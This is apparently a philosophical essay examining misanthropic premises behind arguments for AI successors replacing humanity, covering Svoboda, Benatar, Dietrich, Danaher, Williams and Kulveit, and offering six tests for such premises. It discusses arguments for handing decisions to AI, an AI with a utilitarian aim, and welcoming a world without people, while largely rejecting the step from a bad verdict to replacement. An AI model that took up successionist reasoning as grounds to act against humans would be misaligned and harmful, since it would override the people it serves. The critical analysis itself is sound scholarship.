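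Cooper doesn't add up good and bad deeds, so he doesn't need to decide how much good would offset a given harm. But Svoboda worries that Cooper's focus on shared practices makes it too easy to blame institutions instead of people. People created agriculture and keep it going, he says, so it wasn't forced on them.

Both are partly right about the chicken. One shopper's carelessness is a minor fault, and she didn't design the system that makes it easy. Yet billions of careless shoppers together pay for farms that cause terrible suffering. The treatment of animals is the best evidence for the moral verdict, because the harm is grave and nearly everyone who can afford meat contributes to it.

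### Objections to judging a species

One might object that humankind can't be blamed because, unlike a government or a company, it has no way of making decisions as a group. Svoboda replies that he is describing humans, not blaming them. He thinks the description could be true even if, as the philosopher Galen Strawson argues, nobody is ultimately responsible for being the way they are. We can likewise call a county's roads bad without blaming the roads. This is a good reply, but it means that the judgment that humanity is morally bad cannot by itself show that humans deserve to lose anything.

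Whether humanity counts as morally bad also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with other animals, humans look both exceptionally bad and exceptionally good, since no other animal, as far as we know, has campaigned to end a cruel practice. Everyone falls short of a perfect being, so calling humans bad by that standard would be true but uninformative. Humans might also do worse than some future AI, but that wouldn't make them bad, just as a decent doctor doesn't become a bad one when a better doctor joins the hospital.

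Svoboda can avoid these comparisons by asking what people know and what they could do without unreasonable sacrifice. He judges the species on the distant planet this way, and humans plainly fail the same test in their treatment of farm animals. But apart from a few protesters, nearly everything he tells us about that planet is bad, including a history driven by war and domination. If the probe had also filmed hospitals and parents reading to their children, we might condemn the wars and extinctions without condemning the species.

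Another objection is that a list of atrocities ignores moral progress. Suppose a country commits 100 grave wrongs a year for a century, then reforms and commits only 10 a year for the next century. Its total rises from 10,000 to 11,000, although it commits 90 per cent fewer wrongs each year. A running total can never fall, so it can't show whether people are behaving better. Svoboda replies that much of what we call progress only reduces evils that people created, and that reformers have usually met hostility. Both points are true of the abolition of slavery, but the abolitionists' efforts are also part of humanity's moral record.

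He could answer more effectively that factory farming is recent and vast, so humanity's moral record is not improving everywhere. Some misanthropes can also accept that there is progress. Kidd describes "prospective" misanthropes, who condemn people as they are now by comparison with what they will become. But progress does count against the claim that humans cannot reform. Dietrich needs that claim, whereas Svoboda thinks a moral transformation is extremely unlikely but not impossible.

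Finally, judging humanity as a whole can obscure who did the good and who did the harm. Suppose 990 of a community's 1,000 members each do 10 units of good and 1 of harm, while the other ten each do 1,000 units of harm and no good. Together they do 9,900 units of good and 10,990 of harm, so the community's record is bad even if good and harm count equally. Yet 99 per cent of its members have a good record, and would still have one if harm counted five times as much.

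Svoboda replies that ordinary people take part in wrongdoing rather than just standing by. They support unjust wars and buy the products of cruelty, and when they plead ignorance, it is often because they preferred not to know. This fairly describes many voters and shoppers in rich democracies, but not people who were enslaved or massacred. Those victims belong to humankind as much as their persecutors do, and much of the worst evidence against humanity is also a record of what innocent people like them suffered.

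### The misanthropic case against having children

Some philosophers think humanity's moral failings give people a reason not to have children. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, argues that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast harm, and that humans are such a species. The duty holds unless something outweighs it, which he thinks rarely, if ever, happens. Unlike his better-known claim that it is better never to have been born, this argument concerns the harm the new person will do, so it would apply even if every child had a happy life.

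The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the evidence into harm to humans, to animals and to the environment. About 450,000 homicides occur each year, or roughly one for every 240 human lifetimes. Even if deaths in war doubled that number, the average new person would account for less than a hundredth of a killing. But people slaughter about ten land animals a year for each person alive, which adds up to more than 700 over an average lifetime. Few of us would defend breeding dogs that would each kill 700 smaller animals.

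Benatar's argument is serious, but it relies on averages, and parents can often do better than average. A couple who raise a vegetarian child can expect her to cause far fewer animal deaths. Benatar could reply that her parents can't know in advance whether she will start eating meat at 18.

Svoboda makes a similar argument. He imagines that everyone stopped having children in 1800 and the last people died early in the twentieth century, so the later atrocities of that century never happened. He allows that some justice and kindness would also have been lost, but thinks that, given the Asymmetry Thesis, the loss would probably have been worth it. This leaves out most of what would have been lost. Billions of people enjoyed their lives in the twentieth century, and their enjoyment was valuable even when it wasn't especially virtuous.

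Neither philosopher calls for force. Svoboda says he is not giving personal or policy advice. In The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism*, Benatar says opponents of procreation may share the "eco" part of ecofascism but should oppose the fascism.

### Ways of living with the verdict

Kidd describes four responses to the judgment that humanity is morally bad. The Enemy is violent, the Fugitive withdraws, the Activist tries to reform humanity, and the Quietist accommodates it. They differ in what they do, but not necessarily in how they feel. In Molière's play *The Misanthrope*, Alceste and Philinte agree that people are corrupt. Alceste rages at everyone and finally goes into exile, while Philinte stays polite and keeps his friends.

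Many misanthropes cannot settle on one stance, a painful state that Kidd calls the *misanthropic predicament*. In an interview with The Philosopher, he describes Confucius as moving between anger, optimism and acceptance. He finds a similar conflict in Todd May, who urges reform but also takes extinction seriously. In his Daily Philosophy review of May's book, Kidd treats the call for extinction as a very radical form of Activism, because it aims for people to disappear rather than improve. A plan to replace humanity with better machines would fit the same description. Cooper rejects both extinction and a general end to procreation as nihilistic and unrealistic.

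Halwani helps explain why people who judge humanity to be morally bad can live so differently. He once saw a woman kick a pigeon out of her way on a pavement. A condemning observer would see a corrupt character, while a sympathetic one would see a troubled character shaped by upbringing and bad luck. Both could agree that the kick was cruel and that people often behave like this. Halwani holds that the same judgement of humanity supports either outlook, and that even a condemning misanthrope may feel bound to help people.

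Svoboda is closest to the Activist, though he doesn't expect to win. He thinks the world would be better without humans as they now behave, because they are destroying so many other species. He compares this to choosing between saving the *Mona Lisa* and saving a warehouse of many other masterpieces. He would save the warehouse, even if the *Mona Lisa* were the greatest painting of all. People could save the other species without dying out themselves, and Svoboda agrees that this would be best, but he sees little sign that they want to.

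Even so, Svoboda rejects the hope that people will die off. He hopes for a future free of human wrongdoing, but says nobody should celebrate the process that ends humanity. The distinction is delicate but makes sense, since a man can look forward to inheriting his aunt's house and still drive her to the doctor. Svoboda also thinks our duties remain in force however bad people are. In his view, if humanity will not stop dangerous climate change, it is still worth fighting for three degrees of warming instead of five. He also recommends comedy, because he considers humans too foolish for tragedy.

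Svoboda is not very worried that his view will do harm, partly because he expects hardly anyone to adopt it. This reason is less reassuring with AI, because a few people with a very powerful system might be able to act on a view that almost everyone else rejects.

### From verdict to sentence

None of these philosophers argues that because humanity is bad, someone may kill people or take the world from them. To reach that conclusion, they would need another premise, such as that members of a bad species lose their claim to life, or to their place in the world, whatever they have done individually. Ordinary morality rejects this. Courts try individuals for particular acts, and even a convicted murderer keeps some rights, so a passer-by may not shoot him or take his house.

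The people who built humanity's replacements would themselves be human, so the judgment that humanity is morally bad would apply to them too, just as Svoboda applies it to himself. If he is right that people are good at finding moral excuses for what they already want to do, we should be especially suspicious of engineers who conclude that morality requires them to replace everybody else.

The Asymmetry Thesis makes the inference even harder to defend. We condemn the woman who saved five lives and committed one murder, although she did more good than harm. By the same standard, we should condemn anyone who killed eight billion people to make room for kinder or happier beings. A utilitarian could avoid this conclusion by weighing harm and benefit equally, but then the town in the example has a good record. She might still find that humanity does more harm than good once she counts the harm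 to animals, but her objection would then be to the amount of suffering people cause, and closing the farms would address most of it.

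## How to test a premise about human worth

The eight cases use different low estimates of humanity, and some of their conclusions don't need one at all.

| Case | Low estimate | Stated openly? | Does the conclusion need it? | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietrich's moral machines | Moral verdict, then the stepping-stone view | Yes | Yes, together with the claim that machines would be better | Strong for harm to other species, weak for ordinary crime |
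| Shiller's artificial creatures | Welfare and comparative verdicts | Yes | It needs the comparative verdict | None yet, because nobody has built the creatures |
| Transhumanism | Usually a mild welfare verdict | Yes | Improving people needs only the mild version; replacing them needs more | Strong for the mild version, since people fall ill and age |
| Accelerationists and the "worthy successor" | Stepping-stone view | Often, as a metaphor | Only for welcoming a world without people | Weak: evolution produced intelligence, but that doesn't show what people are for |
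| An AI with a utilitarian aim | Comparative verdict | Yes, as a consequence of the theory | Yes | Hypothetical |
| Accepting a high risk of extinction | Sometimes the comparative verdict | Sometimes | Not if the reason is longer human lives | Nobody knows what an AI civilisation would be worth |
| Handing decisions to AI | Competence verdict | Sometimes | Yes, or the milder claim that AI would govern better | Strong that humans often govern badly, weak that AI would do better |
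| Deep ecology | Moral verdict, in some writers | By those writers | Not for the platform, but for voluntary extinction | Strong for damage to nature, disputed as to who is to blame |

Only Dietrich and some deep ecologists depend on misanthropy in the strict sense. Persson and Savulescu also use the moral verdict, but they want to improve people so that humanity survives. Accusing the others in the table of despising people is the wrong objection, and a critic who makes it may lose the argument even when the conclusion is terrible.

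### Six tests

The first step in testing a premise about human worth is to write it out in full. Richard Sutton, defending succession by AI, said that humanity "has not had a super good track record". This supports his case only if it means that humanity as a whole has done badly by some standard and will go on doing so. Sutton doesn't give the standard, and no other species has run a civilisation whose record we could compare with ours.

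It then helps to identify which of the five estimates the premise expresses, because each needs different evidence. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) uses the slogan "We are just apes" to illustrate stories about human cruelty, human irrationality and the suffering of biological life. These correspond to the moral, competence and welfare estimates respectively, and a transhumanist who repeats the slogan could mean any of them. Massacres are poor evidence that people reason badly, since some killers plan very carefully. The claim that people suffer needs evidence about how their lives go.

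The next test is to remove the premise and check whether the conclusion still holds. Naess and Sessions's call for a much smaller human population does, because too many people can strain nature however kind they are. The case for voluntary extinction is harder to defend without the premise, because people who stopped harming nature wouldn't need to die out. Even an unnecessary premise can influence readers, since someone who has just read how awful people are may be less critical of a bad argument for getting rid of them.

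A fair comparison is between actual humans and actual AIs, or between ideal humans and ideal AIs. Dietrich compares actual humans with ideal AIs. Suppose, with invented scores for conduct, that actual humans get 50 and actual AIs 45, while ideal humans would get 85 and ideal AIs 90. Dietrich's comparison puts AIs 40 points ahead, but the two fair comparisons put them 5 points behind and 5 points ahead. Kulveit describes a related trick, in which a successionist defends the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then argues as if that defense applied to whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it.

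The bridge premise also needs to be written out. In the argument for a permanent handover, it is that the best judge of policy should rule permanently, even over people who object. Applied to humans, that premise would entitle a country's best forecaster to govern it for life. A supporter of handover could answer that the gap in judgment between an AI and a minister will be far larger than the gap between two humans. But then the premise depends on the size of the gap, and the supporter has to explain why a larger gap would create a right to rule.

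The remaining test is to ask who would bear the loss and whether they agreed to it. Shiller rules out force, but people who didn't volunteer could still lose something under his plan. Suppose 99 couples in a hundred choose artificial children and the last couple has a daughter. She would grow up with hardly any other human children and might never find a human partner. She didn't agree to this, so Shiller can't answer every complaint by pointing out that the parents were free to choose. Her case doesn't settle the matter, since people's choices about children always affect their neighbours, and she might be happy among artificial friends.

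### Wanting successors while valuing humans

To test whether the wish for successors always comes from a low opinion of humanity, we can look for people who think highly of humanity and still want successors. Lavazza and Vilaça are a counterexample, because they want artificial heirs precisely in order to preserve human value. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing beyond Earth has value in itself, and humans are worth far more than other earthly creatures, then humans are the most significant beings in the cosmos.

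Lavazza and Vilaça imagine a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses. Before the end, humanoid robots would learn particular people's memories, characters and habits. They model this on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies. Nobody could build billions of such robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça consider artists, old people with rich experience and moral heroes, but they doubt that a population of kind and submissive robots would make the best society.

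They would leave the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, because human decisions are biased and inconsistent and people probably couldn't agree in time. They also suggest using such algorithms to guide public decisions now, to help prevent the disaster. So they combine the highest possible estimate of human value with a low estimate of human competence. This is consistent, because someone can value people highly without trusting their judgment. But somebody would still have to specify what counts as a flourishing society, which is the hardest part of the decision.

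In a commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler calls the proposal an insurance policy and asks whether the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent and the heirs would preserve a fifth of humanity's value, building them is worth as much as reducing the risk by one percentage point. Prevention is then the better investment if the same money would reduce the risk by more than that. Erler accepts that having no fallback might be irresponsible, since prevention can fail.

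Erler is more doubtful about heirs that feel nothing. Lavazza and Vilaça think that such robots would still preserve part of what matters, because they could behave well, continue science and perhaps restart life from chemicals. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano brilliantly. His comparison is persuasive about what the robots' existence would be worth to the robots themselves. Robots that tried to bring back conscious life could still be useful, as a seed bank is, but their value would depend on whether they succeeded.

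Insurance can also make people careless. In the earlier example, a benefit of 10 and a loss of 100 justified a risk of up to 9 per cent. If heirs would preserve 20 of the 100, the limit rises to 11 per cent. Valuing humanity very highly can therefore lead people to adopt a plan that makes risking humanity look more acceptable.

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, starts from the meaning that later generations give to our own lives. He takes this idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asks us to imagine living to a normal old age while knowing that everyone else will die in a catastrophe 30 days after our death. In another version nobody dies early, but the whole species is infertile. Scheffler expects that either discovery would rob many of our activities of their point. Few people would spend decades looking for a cancer treatment that nobody would be alive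 to need. Danaher's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The human-like lives that continue after ours are an important source of meaning for us.
2. We have reason to make that source more secure.
3. Artificial offspring could share our values and continue our art, science and moral efforts, and they would be less fragile than humans.
4. So we have reason to create them.

Artificial offspring could also survive long journeys through space, and producing them wouldn't put the burdens of pregnancy on women. Danaher doesn't want people to stop having children, and he accepts that other considerations, such as the danger from very intelligent robots, might outweigh his argument.

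His argument depends on placing a high value on what people do, since there would be no point in continuing worthless projects. He does borrow from David Benatar, suggesting that we create beings who need not feel cold, hunger or pain as a hedge against the possibility that human life is a harm. If we delete that suggestion, the argument loses one supporting point but still stands.

Danaher argues that artificial heirs would serve as well as human ones by repeating Scheffler's thought experiment with a next generation of robots like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He thinks their destruction would trouble us about as much as the destruction of a human generation. Perhaps it would, but a woman may grieve as deeply for a friend as for her sister and still not accept another friend as a replacement for the sister. A better test would be to ask people who had just learned that humanity was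 infertile whether robot heirs would console them completely. Many would probably feel some relief and much sadness.

He is less convincing about consciousness. He thinks we can only infer it from behaviour, in people as in machines, so we should worry no more that robots might be unfeeling than that other people might be. But other people also have brains like ours, and behaviour is weaker evidence in a machine that has learned to imitate people. Lavazza and Vilaça concede that advanced language models could easily pass one proposed behavioural test for consciousness unless their training prevented it.

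The argument from meaning also supports only heirs who resemble us. Danaher says their abilities should be within the human range or slightly beyond it, so that they still care about our projects. The argument therefore doesn't support building a superintelligence with its own interests and leaving the world to it.

### Loyalty to humans

Premises that favour humanity deserve the same scrutiny. In the essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams denies that humans are important to the universe. He regards the idea of a cosmic point of view as a relic of an enchanted picture of the world. Without such a point of view, humans can't be cosmically unimportant either. Someone who looks at the stars and concludes that human life is trivial mistakenly assumes a cosmic point of view, as does someone who thinks the stars exist for our sake.

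Humans matter to us. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. For Williams, "it's a human being" is already a reason to help, and we don't have to support it by citing the person's abilities.

Williams thinks the preference for humans differs from racism and sexism. Racists and sexists who had to justify themselves usually made false claims about their victims' intelligence or character, but the preference for humans doesn't depend on such claims. Victims of racism and sexism could also speak for themselves, whereas the only question about animals is how we should treat them. This last point may not apply to AI, because machines can already argue. Williams recognised the same difficulty with intelligent aliens, and says that if they arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them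 would have seriously underestimated the problem.

Williams's essay also contains a low estimate of life's worth. Some utilitarians judge actions from the standpoint of an ideal observer who takes in everyone's experiences impartially. Williams replies that anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would want to annihilate the planet. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reports that Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu objected that such an observer would take in all the happiness too. Grau, who defends Williams, suggests that so much suffering would torment any sane person beyond what joy could make up for. That may be true, but it concerns how much one mind can bear, and the case for annihilating the planet would have to show that the lives on it aren't worth living. A nurse who felt every patient's pain at once would collapse, even if all the patients were glad to be alive.

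Williams then imagines benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He thinks that people who hope to rise above every human prejudice might have to agree, and he asks them, "Which side are you on?" Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right", though he thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing us.

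Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends only on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon, and expects we wouldn't much mind. Grau replies that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it weakens loyalty to humans as an objection to successors. If silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, then perhaps artificial children who grow up in human families can be too.

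The right to life is reason enough to resist aliens who mean to kill us, without any appeal to loyalty to humanity. Loyalty matters more when nobody's rights are at stake, for example if people might freely choose artificial children and let humanity end. In that case, someone who wants humans to exist in a thousand years needs a reason other than the right not to be killed.

In her LessWrong essay *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) grants that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify, and says she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind. She would not have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She could accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed it, and she thinks a worthy AI successor would be worth building if extinction were almost inevitable. She also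 rejects the stepping-stone view, saying that she values her children whether or not they can produce grandchildren.

Panickssery calls this preference hardwired. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who vigorously oppose him, and works hard to resist it. He is right that a preference isn't good just because it is innate. Panickssery defends hers better in the comments, where she says it would be strange to ask other people to prefer her family to their own. She expects them to agree only that everyone may prefer their own family, and that the species should continue. A wish that so many people share about their own future deserves some respect wherever it comes from, as long as fulfilling it wrongs nobody else.

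That condition is essential, because people have used loyalty to their own kind to excuse conquest, slavery and massacre. Williams warns of the lies and violence that often accompany group loyalty, and he thinks critics of speciesism quite often have a point about particular ways of treating animals. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's child, but she may not burn the stranger's furniture to keep her child warm. In the same way, loyalty can justify refusing to make way for machines, but it can't justify tormenting conscious ones or keeping pigs in misery. What loyalty permits is less clear when humans and conscious machines need the same land or energy, and neither Williams nor Panickssery offers a rule for that.

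Defenders of humanity can also make unfair comparisons. Kulveit argues that people could become much smarter and wiser, and that the best option is to leave decisions to smart and wise humans. Those humans are hypothetical, like Dietrich's machines. If the possibility of better humans counts in favour of waiting, the possibility of better AIs must also be considered, and it may favour waiting too, since nobody has built them yet.

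### Why low estimates spread

Kulveit mainly asks why ideas that devalue humanity spread among people who build AI, whether or not the ideas are true. Most of these people know the arguments that AI could end humanity, yet they are helping to speed up its development and want to think well of themselves. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this tension to catch on. To someone who believes human life is cruel, foolish and miserable, risking it seems less dreadful. A builder who believes humanity's treatment of animals and nature makes it fair for something better to replace us can even feel heroic. Other beliefs also relieve the tension, such as that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. Kulveit considers successionism a less common response.

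The explanation is plausible, but he offers no measurements. He says the tension is stronger for people socially closer to the development of advanced AI, and that it grows as that AI gets nearer. Researchers could test this by asking the same people what they think of humanity before and after they join an AI company. Comparing employees with outsiders would not be enough, because people who already thought little of humanity might be keener to take the job.

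Even a correct explanation of why people hold these ideas would not show that the ideas are false. A man who wants his rival's job has a motive to think the rival incompetent, but the rival may still be incompetent. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he sets its truth aside and gives only brief counter-arguments in an appendix. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety. People who warn of extinction can also feel heroic. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about ideas of AI doom.

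A person's motives affect how much we can learn from the fact that they hold a belief. Suppose we are undecided, at 50 per cent, about whether machines would be better heirs than humans. An engineer with nothing at stake would have a 60 per cent chance of accepting the claim if it were true and a 10 per cent chance if it were false, so her agreement should raise our confidence to 86 per cent. If her job gives her a motive that raises her chance of accepting the claim when it is false to 50 per cent, her agreement should raise our confidence to only 55 per cent. The same calculation applies to someone whose career depends on AI being dangerous. We can check for ourselves any arguments these people give, whatever their motives.
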